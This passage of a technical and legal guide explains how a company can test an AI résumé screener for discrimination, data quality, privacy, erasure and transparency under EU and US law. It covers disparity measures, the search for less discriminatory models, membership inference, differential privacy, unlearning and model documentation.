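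In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court said that the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women who could and couldn't meet a requirement. The requirement was two years' employment, which 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met, and the Court considered that difference relatively small. Women met the requirement at 0.89 times the rate of men, but they were 38% more likely than men to fail it.

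In some judgments, courts seem to ask whether the protected group makes up most of the people who lost out. Wachter and colleagues call this test "negative dominance" and think courts should drop it. The test gives smaller groups less protection. In their example, a company has 100 white and ten black employees, and its policy harms all ten black employees and ten of the white employees. Black employees are not a majority of those harmed, so the company passes the test.

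The argument about verdicts is convincing, but a company still needs evidence before it releases a model. Wachter and colleagues accept that software can gather that evidence and give an early warning. The release gate's 0.80 threshold is meant only for those purposes.

### Comparing applicants for the same job

As a standard statistic for that evidence, Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity. Demographic disparity exists when a protected group's share of the people rejected is larger than its share of the people accepted. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share some relevant attribute R, such as the job they applied for:

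```
disparity in R = women's share of those rejected in R
                 − women's share of those accepted in R
```

Suppose the 600 men and 400 women in the screener's test had applied for two different jobs:

| | Men advancing | Women advancing | Women among those accepted | Women among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 144 of 360 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Job B | 36 of 240 (15%) | 42 of 280 (15%) | 53.8% | 53.8% |
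| Both jobs | 180 of 600 (30%) | 90 of 400 (22.5%) | 33.3% | 42.5% |

The overall disparity is about nine percentage points, but within each job the disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because 70% of the women applied for job B, which is harder to get, compared with 40% of the men.

This reversal is a form of Simpson's paradox, and the best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Wachter and colleagues analysed published figures for six departments. Across the six, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. When the departments' figures were averaged, weighted by number of applicants, women were 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a small difference in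 their favour.

Wachter and colleagues want companies to report the size of the disparity. They leave it to courts to decide how much disparity is too much and which attributes are reasonable to split by.

### When splitting hides discrimination

The choice of attribute can determine the result. Suppose every number in the table stays the same, but job A is renamed "no career break" and job B "career break". The screener now advances 40% of people without a break and 15% of people with one, and within each row it advances men and women at the same rate. The disparity is again zero, but the comparison has removed the penalty for career breaks, which is what an applicant would complain about. That penalty is the neutral practice that disadvantages women. The employer has to justify it, but splitting by career break assumes that the employer already has.

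Splitting the results by job is usually legitimate because applicants choose a job before the screener scores them, and employers can reasonably have different standards for different jobs. It stops being legitimate if the employer influenced the choice, for example by showing advertisements for job A mainly to men or by steering women who asked about it towards job B. Splitting the results by the model's score bands is never legitimate as a test of the model, since people with the same score get the same result by design.

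An equal rate within each job doesn't prove equal treatment either. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out. The screener might reward women for volunteer work and mark them down for career breaks. A woman with a career break and no volunteer work would then receive the penalty without the offsetting reward.

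Reducing one inequality in a model's predictions can leave others in place. Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, trained a model on US census data to predict high incomes while giving men and women similar results within each occupation. It predicted a high income for 24% of women and 28% of men, but for more than 85% of people in the top 5% by capital gains and fewer than 24% of everyone else. EU-wide law does not prohibit discrimination based on wealth, but some member states' laws do, so whether that gap matters legally depends on the country.

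A company that tries controlling for enough different attributes will probably find one that makes the disparity disappear. It should therefore choose the attributes with a lawyer before seeing any results, write down the reason for each, and always report the overall disparity next to the conditional one.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The reviewer might also use error-based measures, such as whether the screener rejects suitable women more often than suitable men. But these measures can conflict with each other and with the impact ratio. For example, 50 people might be suitable for the job in one group of 100 applicants, and 20 in another group of 100. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates.

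| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people advanced | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unsuitable people advanced | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The model has the same precision for both groups, and misses the same share of suitable people. However, an unsuitable person in the first group is four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable person in the second. The false positive rate follows from the other figures:

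```
false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate)
                      × (1 − precision) / precision
                      × (1 − miss rate)

first group:  0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20
second group: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05
```

No change to the model can remove this difference while precision and miss rates stay equal, unless the base rates are also equal or the model never advances an unsuitable person. The impact ratio is also 0.40. Raising it to 0.80 without changing the first group's results would require advancing 40 people from the second group, of whom at most 20 are suitable, so precision for that group would fall to 50% or less.

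The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a tool some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites research showing that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. The tool's maker replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true if the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. Meding warns that developers can exploit such conflicts by picking the measure that makes their model look fair.

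Courts in the US and the EU normally start from who gets the favourable outcome, which supports using selection rates rather than error rates. Error rates depend on knowing who was suitable. In the résumé data, "suitable" means that a recruiter invited the person, so the second group's 20% may itself result from discrimination. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend "bias transforming" measures, which don't take past decisions as the standard of fairness. The company could use selection rates to find a gap and, if it can get data on job performance, use error rates as evidence about whether the gap is justified.

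### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If an engineer retrains the screener on a different random sample of the same applications, the new model will score some people differently, though its overall accuracy may hardly change. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It matters legally because a developer who can produce many equally accurate models can choose the one with the smallest gap in outcomes between groups.

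*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. It also argues that it makes little sense for an employer to call its model "necessary" if a reasonable effort would have found a less discriminatory one. Searching for alternatives would then be part of the employer's defence at the second step of a US case. Title VII, as amended in 1991, puts the burden of proving the alternative on the applicant, so the argument is partly about what courts should do. But it also has a practical basis. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* points out that the straightforward ways of finding an alternative require access to the trained model or much of its data, which a rejected applicant usually doesn't have.

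The largest experiment here supports the claim that models vary. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about four million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Among models trained with the same dataset and method, the gap in selection rates between white and non-white people often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy almost always varied by less than five.

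That spread is between the best and worst of thousands of models, so a normal search will gain much less. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple search. They trained 100 models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured it again on fresh data. These are the average changes on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, compared with a typical model from the same search:

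| Type of model | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest | −1.0 point | +0.012 |

Utility here rises with correct selections and falls with wrong ones. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, became fairer, and its utility increased. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the search did not significantly reduce the gap, which was already tiny.

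Laufer and colleagues also show why the fresh data matters. Anyone who has the answers for past applicants can write a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another by listing whom to select, but that rule would be useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its projected performance. It must be reasonable to expect the model to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller disparity. A complex model that beats a simple one on old data might not meet this definition.

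Laufer and colleagues prove that, on a fixed population, a trade-off between fairness and utility is unavoidable only above a certain level of utility. This answers an objection employers may raise, that fairness always reduces accuracy. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, if utility is measured as recall minus the false positive rate, the trade-off begins at 0.77. The model in the table scores 0.69, so in principle there is a rule with equal selection rates and at least as much utility. But the proof covers all possible rules, including ones that could only come from knowing everyone's suitability in advance, so a real search might not find one that works.

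### A small loss of accuracy

Suppose the résumé company's search finds a version that is 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the original but raises the women's ratio from 0.75 to 0.86. Among the 1,000 applicants, the new version advances 103 women instead of 90 and still advances 180 men. Its decisions match the recruiters' in two fewer cases.

Two cases are too few to show that the new version is worse. If the versions disagree about 40 applicants, with the original matching the recruiters on 21 and the new one on 19, the standard error of the difference is about six applicants (the square root of 40). The improvement in the ratio is also uncertain, because the new ratio's 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 1.06 and a model picked as the best of many tends to look better than it is. The company should test the new version on fresh applications, which the release gate would require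 anyway.

If the improvement holds up, an employer would find it hard to defend using the original version. In a US court, the applicant would argue that the new version serves the same purpose, and the employer would have to explain why two extra disagreements with recruiters matter to its business. In Germany, the employer would have to argue that the larger disadvantage was necessary even though its own supplier had a version that caused less. A loss of five percentage points would make the case much closer, and the outcome would depend on whether those points were related to job performance.

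The company may worry that its search creates evidence against it, since the files will include rejected models with smaller gaps. Laufer and colleagues found that this happens in honest searches. With the random forest on the Adult data, the model they picked had the smallest gap on fresh data only 37% of the time. They advise against penalising firms for having considered and rejected such models. That advice does not bind courts, so the company should write down its rule for choosing a model before it trains any.

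### When the company can stop

A search by retraining has no natural end. Hays and colleagues offer a stopping rule. It calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best one so far, then multiplies it by the current gap, since no improvement can be larger than the whole gap. With 95% confidence, after t models:

```
chance of improvement ≤ 1 − ( (t − 1)/0.05 + 1 ) ^ ( −1/(t − 1) )

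after 60 models:   11.3% × 4.25 points ≈ 0.48 points
after 200 models:   4.1% × 4.25 points ≈ 0.17 points
```

The gap in the company's new version is 4.25 points. After training 200 models, the company could tell a court that it would expect one more to reduce the gap by less than 0.2 percentage points. This limit is conservative, since in experiments by Hays and colleagues, actual gains fell to hundredths of a percent per new model after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. But they trained each model on at most a few thousand records and warn that results in industry may differ.

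The rule covers only the search the company chose to run. If every model learns from the same biased recruiter decisions, training thousands more won't correct the bias. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends also comparing different families of models, with mortgage lending as its example. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a statistical test of whether any less discriminatory alternative exists, given limited data.

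The company also has to say what gain is too small to justify the cost, and US law is vague about that. Hays and colleagues report that the US housing department said in 2020 that firms needn't accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that an alternative doesn't fail just because it costs somewhat more. The models Hays and colleagues trained cost about $0.00004 each, so cost would be a weak reason to reject an alternative to a small screening model. It would be a stronger reason for a company that has to retrain a large language model for every attempt.

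### Repairs that use group membership

The safest repair is to remove the cause of the gap. If the screener penalises career breaks and nothing suggests that they affect job performance, engineers can take them out of the model. This changes the rule for everyone, regardless of sex.

The riskiest repair is to give groups different cut-offs, for example by interviewing men who score at least 70 and women who score at least 66. This closes the gap directly, but it treats people with the same score differently because of their sex. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. In the EU this would be direct discrimination unless it qualified as positive action, a measure that favours a disadvantaged group. The Court of Justice has kept that exception narrow. In *Kalanke* it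 rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women, and in *Marschall* it accepted a preference that, unlike an automatic four-point advantage, gave way when an individual assessment showed that a man had stronger reasons for promotion.

Lawyers disagree most about repairs that use group data during development but not when the model scores people. Engineers can give some training examples more weight, or use a tool such as Fairlearn to limit the gap between groups during training. The finished model applies one rule to everyone and doesn't need to know anyone's sex. Critics can object that the developer still chose that rule because of its effects on men and women, or on racial groups. The Justice Department objects to disparate-impact liability on similar grounds.

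In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a promotion exam because of how the results differed by race, after firefighters had already studied for it and passed. But the Court also said that employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A developer who compares models before release therefore seems to be acting lawfully under *Ricci*.

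Choosing among retrained models is easier to defend than adding a fairness constraint, because no individual model learned from group membership. The third step of a US case under Title VII also supports this approach. Employers are liable at that step for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, and nobody can identify one without comparing results by group, so it would be odd if the comparison were itself illegal. But courts haven't settled how far this reasoning extends, and the company should get legal advice before it uses race in any part of training.

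### What the AI Act adds

Discrimination law mostly operates after someone has suffered a disadvantage and complained, but Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that people rejected by an algorithm may never learn that they have reason to complain. The AI Act requires work before a system is released. Meding identifies three main provisions on discrimination for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to identify and manage risks to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. Article 10 requires them to look for bias in data and act on it, including bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs.

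Meding mainly criticizes these duties for concentrating on the data that goes into a model. Article 15(4) regulates outputs only for systems that keep learning after release, and the Act doesn't define "bias". Meding concludes that existing discrimination law still largely governs the fairness of results from an ordinary screener, which stays fixed once sold. A company could therefore balance its training data carefully, satisfy Article 10, and still sell a screener that unlawfully disadvantages women.

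Meding is right about Article 10, but a provider that tested only its data would risk breaching other parts of the Act. A company can hardly identify the risk of discrimination under Article 9 without checking whom its model rejects. Annex IV also requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". The Act sets no limit on those impacts, so a provider that has measured and documented them must still look to discrimination law to determine whether they are lawful.

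## Checking training data for quality, privacy and rights

The AI Act has separate duties for data, and the résumé company can check many of them before it trains a model, though good data doesn't guarantee a lawful screener. Under Article 10, the data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system must suit the system's purpose. It has to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and gaps as possible. The company has to decide what "sufficiently" means, as it did with "appropriate" accuracy.

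### Representative of whom

The data has to represent the people the provider intends customers to use the system on. For the German version of the screener, those are the people who will apply for jobs with the company's German customers. Germany's population, its workforce and the people past customers hired are all the wrong comparison, although good statistics exist for the first two. Applications from New York would be a poor substitute even with the right mix of men and women, because German applicants often include a photo and date of birth, and their qualifications have different names.

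Suppose the first German customers supply 2,000 recent applications, and the company compares them with the 20,000 in its training data:

| | Training data | Expected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 40% |
| Applications for warehouse jobs | 50% | 50% |
| Women applying for warehouse jobs | 2% | 15% |

A check that looked at sex and job separately would pass, although the training data has only 400 applications from women for warehouse jobs. If recruiters invited one in ten, the model has only 40 examples of women they invited. The company should compare combinations of attributes, and set a minimum number of applications for each combination as well as a minimum share. Giving those 400 applications 7.5 times the weight would correct their share but add no new people. If the company can't find more applications from women for warehouse jobs, it could exclude those jobs from the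 product's intended purpose.

Training data that exactly matches the expected applicants can still be misleading. If employers advertise warehouse jobs mainly to men, few women will apply, and data that matches this pool will reproduce the shortage. Comparing the data with the applicant pool also won't reveal any bias in recruiters' decisions. Representative data is also different from balanced data. Buscemi and colleagues include a control for "balanced representation", but a dataset with equal numbers of men and women wouldn't represent a pool that is 60% men.

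The company should also break down errors by group. If it compares 500 records with the original applications and finds mistakes in ten, the overall error rate is 2%. But if all ten belong to the 40 applicants with foreign degrees, the rate for that group is 25%. The company should check for duplicates too, because an application that appears in both the training and test data makes the model look more accurate than it is.

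### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't special categories, so the company can compare men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to the ban to compare ethnic groups.

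Article 10(5) of the AI Act used to provide one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted it and put a wider version in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must follow the GDPR and also meet six conditions:

| Condition | A check the company could run |
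|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job effectively. | A reviewer confirms that a dated note lists the alternatives and explains why they fall short. |
| Technical limits restrict reuse, and security is state of the art, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). | An engineer tries to open the ethnicity data from the training environment, and the attempt must fail. |
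| Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls. | A script compares the access log with the list of authorised staff. |
| No other party receives or accesses the data. | A reviewer checks the transfer logs and contracts. |
| The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. | A script searches storage and backups after that date. |
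| The company's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary. | A lawyer reads the explanation before collection starts. |

The ban on sharing means an outside auditor can't have a copy of the ethnicity data, so the company should run the calculation itself and hand over group totals. The ban may also rule out the arrangement that researchers designed with InfoJobs, in which an independent third party collects applicants' answers and the company never sees them. This protects applicants better than letting the company hold the answers, but the third party looks like one of the "other parties" that Article 4a excludes.

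Deletion also prevents anyone from rerunning the test on the same people. The company should keep the group totals, the script and the model version as evidence, and collect a new sample for the next release.

Article 4a extends the exception to employers that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, but doesn't oblige either group to look for bias. In January 2026, National Law Review reported that two EU data protection bodies wanted to keep the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, and the final text applies that requirement to everyone. According to a recital, the exception should be available before the high-risk rules apply, so that providers can prepare. Guessing ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the conditions, since the guesses are also data about ethnic origin.

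### When the model itself is personal data

Deleting the applications after training may not remove all the personal data, because some of it can remain in the model's weights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, issued an opinion on this at the Irish authority's request. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and leaves authorities to decide case by case.

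A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data used in training from its weights or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use. For example, a language model trained on résumés might complete a person's name with their real phone number. A model that returns only a score is much less likely to reveal such details, but it may still reveal whose applications it was trained on.

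The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model. In the EDPB's view, the company could keep using such a model even if it had trained the model on unlawfully processed data, although the GDPR would still cover each new résumé. If the model isn't anonymous, an employer that runs it should assess whether the developer obtained and used the data lawfully. The company also needs documents to support a claim of anonymity. If an authority can't use those documents to confirm that the company took effective measures to anonymize the model, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability duty without proving that the weights contain anyone's data.

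The EDPB has since developed its approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it released for consultation. The draft follows a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The screener might be anonymous for an employer who can only upload résumés and read scores, but not for the company's engineers, who have the weights and the old applications. The Commission has also proposed redefining personal data in line with that ruling, and National Law Review reported in February 2026 that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor were uneasy about the proposal.

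The draft also suggests comparing the screener with a model trained without a particular past applicant's application. Suppose someone uses the screener to infer that this applicant had a career break. If the inference works equally well with the second model, it comes from general patterns, but if it works only with the original, it depends on the applicant's own data.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

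A membership inference test uses the same idea to check whether a given record was in the training data. Models tend to fit the records they trained on better than similar new ones. The tester gives the screener an old application, measures how closely the score matches the recruiter's decision, and flags the application as a training record if the match is unusually close. Stronger versions train extra models with and without the record to learn how close the match usually is in each case.

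Suppose the company has 30,000 old applications, picks 20,000 at random for training and keeps the rest out. It then tests 10,000 from each group:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 400 | 9,600 | True positive rate 4% |
| Not in the training data | 10 | 9,990 | False positive rate 0.1% |

Overall, the test is right 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But 400 of the 410 applications it flags were in the training data. This is why researchers report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. Similarly, under the EDPB's draft, an attack that correctly infers one employee's salary doesn't count as effective if the attacker can't tell which employee's salary it got right.

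A flag is weaker evidence in a larger pool. Among a million job seekers, 20,000 of whom were in the training data, the same test would correctly flag about 800 people and wrongly flag about 980.

Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive, since it might reveal to someone's current employer that they had applied for other jobs. An attack that correctly infers membership is therefore good evidence that the model leaks something about individuals, even if nobody can recover the text of an application. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model does not leak. As the EDPB notes, passing tests against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks, so the company should record which ones it tried and how much access the tester had.

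An outsider also can't easily use membership inference to prove that a developer trained a model on their data. The company could measure its false positive rate because it had held back comparable applications at random. A novelist who suspects that a language model was trained on her book has no such comparison group. If she compares it with books published after the model's training ended, the test may detect the difference in dates rather than whether her book was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues, whom the EDPB cites, argue this in their 2024 paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*.

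### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what any such attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the training procedure. The usual method limits how much each record can change the weights at each step of training, then adds random noise. A procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one record never changes the probability of any outcome by more than a set amount:

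```
P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ
```

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values protect people more. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails. If the outcome is "the test flags this record", the probability on the left is the true positive rate and the probability on the right is the false positive rate:

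```
true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ
```

With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful cap |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which rules nothing out. A model trained that way may still resist every known attack, but only tests could provide evidence of this.

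The company can also use the formula to check its own work. If its engineers report ε = 1 but the membership test finds a true positive rate of 4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 40, far above the permitted 2.7. With only ten false positives, chance affects the measured ratio, but not enough to explain that difference. There is probably a bug in the engineers' code or a mistake in their calculation of ε.

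The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each application counts as a separate record, the limit for someone who sent five is based on 5ε. At ε = 1, that raises the limit from 0.27% to about 15%. The company should therefore protect all of an applicant's records together. It should also repeat its accuracy and group tests, because the added noise makes models less accurate, often most for small groups.

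The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that authorities should look for, but it doesn't set a value for ε. As with robustness, the company has to choose a threshold and justify it.

### Responding to a request for erasure

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example when the company no longer needs it. To comply, the company has to know which datasets contain the person's data and which models were trained on them. Buscemi and colleagues call this lineage tracking and list it as a control. If a model trained on the data is anonymous, the company only has to delete the stored data. Otherwise it has to deal with the model as well.

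The most reliable response is to train a new model without the application. The screener is small and takes little compute to train, so the company could retrain it every month to handle all the requests it has received. The maker of a large language model can't realistically retrain it that often.

That maker might instead add an output filter, which blocks answers containing the person's data but leaves the weights unchanged. According to the EDPB, such measures can make data harder to obtain through queries but may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. A filter could be adequate for a model that customers use over the internet, but it offers little protection once they can download the weights.

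Approximate unlearning changes a model's weights without retraining the model from scratch. In gradient ascent, a common method, engineers reverse the usual training on the data to be forgotten, so that the model becomes less likely to give the correct answers. They often add a second objective to preserve the model's other knowledge.

Two experiments from 2026 show how unlearning can fail. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people with birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers. They trained a language model to memorise these details, then applied five unlearning methods to some of them. After one version of gradient ascent, the model typically answered questions about the erased postcodes with nonsense. But the method had pushed the correct letters and digits to the bottom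 of the model's rankings, so the researchers could recover up to 97% of the postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each step.

That figure is the most striking result, not an average, and the attack requires access to the model's internal probabilities. Still, the usual test, asking the model for the postcode, wrongly indicated that the data had gone.

The other experiment tested compression. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits to save memory, a step called quantization. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tried seven unlearning methods on questions about fictitious authors. Three hadn't made the model forget in the first place. The other four had, but some of the correct answers came back when the researchers simulated 4-bit compression:

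| Method | Correct answers after unlearning | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% |

Compression to 8 bits did not restore any of the forgotten answers. Khan and Sohel's own method kept the model's accuracy on questions it was supposed to forget below 5% at every level of compression, but accuracy on questions it was supposed to remember also fell below 5%, compared with more than 50% for the other four methods.

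*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains how compression can undo unlearning. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and the compressed model can only store steps of 0.1, both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. But this doesn't happen in every model. Khan and Sohel saw 4-bit compression undo unlearning when the unlearning changes sat in a small add-on to the model, but not after they merged the changes into the main weights. Hu and colleagues found that compression recovered little of the private data in their study. So a developer should test the exact version that customers will run.

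A good test also needs a comparison, since almost any model can relearn a fact with more training. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data and gives both the same amount of related training. If the unlearned model recovers the facts systematically faster, it probably still held some of the information. The screener's developers could easily train such a comparison model, but they could then release that model instead of the unlearned one.

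The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft, accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. When special-category data appears in a model's output, it recommends prompt action, such as stronger filters, with unlearning as a longer-term possibility. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that the draft acknowledges the technical limits but doesn't always adjust its demands to fit them. The objection is reasonable for large language models, but it wouldn't help the résumé company, for which retraining is practical.

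### Copyright opt-outs and training summaries

If the company licenses a general-purpose language model, it also depends on data that others collected, often by scraping websites. For text and data mining, EU copyright law allows people to copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. Article 53 requires the model's maker to have a copyright policy that covers how it identifies and respects these opt-outs.

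Many websites opt out of data collection through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. To show that it followed these rules, a developer can record the address of every page it collects, the time of the visit, the name of its crawler, and the robots.txt file in force at that moment. A script can then check whether the file allowed the visit. Without the stored file, a later check could only use the website's current rules, which may have changed.

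This establishes that the crawler followed the website's instructions, but the website's owner may not own the copyright. If a blog copies an article from a newspaper that blocks crawlers, the blog's robots.txt might still allow the visit. A website can also block one company's crawler by name but admit another crawler, and the blocked company could then buy that crawler's archive. The script would also miss an opt-out in a website's terms of use. Whether such an opt-out is legally valid depends on how courts read the rule that opt-outs for online content be machine-readable.

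A website's objection to scraping also matters under data protection law. The EDPB recommends excluding websites that clearly oppose scraping, because people who post there have less reason to expect that a developer will collect their data. But the absence of a robots.txt file doesn't mean that people have consented to the use of their personal data. A page that passes the copyright check can therefore still contain personal data that the developer has no legal basis to process.

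The developer's public summary of the training content must follow a template from the European Commission. It must list the main types of data and their sources, including large public datasets, licensed data and scraped websites. Large developers must also name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by how much content they took from each.

A developer can check its summary by recalculating that list from its collection records and comparing the two. An outsider can check that the summary exists and covers every part of the template, but can't tell whether it is complete. A photographer who finds her website on the list knows that the developer scraped it, but not which pictures it used. If her website isn't listed, it may still have been scraped as part of the other 90%. For personal data, the EDPB's draft goes further and recommends a searchable list of domains and page addresses,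 with the dates of collection, wherever possible.

### An erasure request as a compliance pattern

The résumé company owes neither the copyright policy nor the summary, but it will almost certainly receive erasure requests. Its pattern for them might look like this:

| Part | Erasure in the résumé screener |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | Where the right to erasure applies, the company must delete the applicant's personal data without undue delay (GDPR, Article 17). |
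| Interpretation | The company treats the screener as personal data unless it has good evidence of anonymity. Erasure covers the application, every copy of it, and every model that trained on it. The company retrains from scratch and doesn't rely on approximate unlearning. |
| Check | A script searches all datasets and backups for the applicant, finds the models that trained on their data, and reads the new model's list of training records. Once a year, staff also plant 100 made-up applicants in the data, request their erasure and follow the results. |
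| Pass mark | Within one month, no trace of the applicant remains in any dataset or in the training list of any model in use. All 100 made-up applicants must also be gone. |
| Evidence | The date of the request, the script's output, the old and new dataset and model versions, and the date when each customer switched to the new model. |
| Response to failure | The release gate blocks any model whose training list contains an erased record. If the retrained model fails another check, a lawyer decides whether the old one can stay in use while engineers fix the problem, and the company tells the applicant about the delay. |

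The one-month limit matches the GDPR's normal deadline for answering a request. The made-up applicants are there to test whether the search finds every copy of a person's data. A training list isn't enough to check this if the company has stored someone under two spellings of their name. Even if all 100 made-up applicants disappear, the search could be missing nearly 3% of applicants.

The company also has to keep a record of whose data it has erased, or an engineer who restores an old backup could put an erased application back into the training data. It can keep a list with a scrambled identifier for each person and check every restored file against it. The company can still match those identifiers to people, so the list is also personal data, and the company should use it only for this check.

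## Testing documents, reasons and labels against transparency rules

Transparency rules require developers and their customers to give people certain information. An employer needs to know what its résumé screener does badly, rejected applicants may have a right to know why they were rejected, and readers may need to know that a machine wrote a text. Article 13 of the AI Act says that the instructions for a high-risk system must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Completeness, correctness and clarity need separate checks: whether the information is there, whether it is true, and whether its reader can use it.

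Checking that required information is present is the easiest part to automate. Suppose the screener's instructions include the line "Recall: 70%". A script can find that line, but to check that the figure is correct, the company has to rerun the test on the version it is selling. Even if the figure is correct, a recruiter may think it means that 70% of high scorers are good candidates, which is closer to precision. The company could only discover this misreading through a trial with recruiters.

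### Model cards, datasheets and the documents the law requires

Researchers designed standard documents for models and data before the AI Act existed. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a short document published with a model that gives its intended use, test data, performance for different groups, and known limits. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed a similar document for datasets, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Its questions cover why the dataset's creators collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned it, and which uses to avoid.

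The AI Act requires two main documents for a high-risk system, and they have different readers:

| | Technical documentation (Article 11) | Instructions for use (Article 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Authorities and assessors | Deployers, such as employers |
| Purpose | To show that the system complies | To let deployers interpret the output and use the system properly |
| Contents | Design, data, tests, risk management, human oversight, changes and the plan for monitoring after sale | Intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, suitable input data, human oversight and maintenance |

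A model card and a datasheet would supply part of both, but neither describes the whole product. Even an excellent model card for the screener could leave out how a recruiter should overrule a score.

When documentation is voluntary, developers often leave out the awkward parts. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. A script that looks for empty sections would catch these gaps, so it is worth running.

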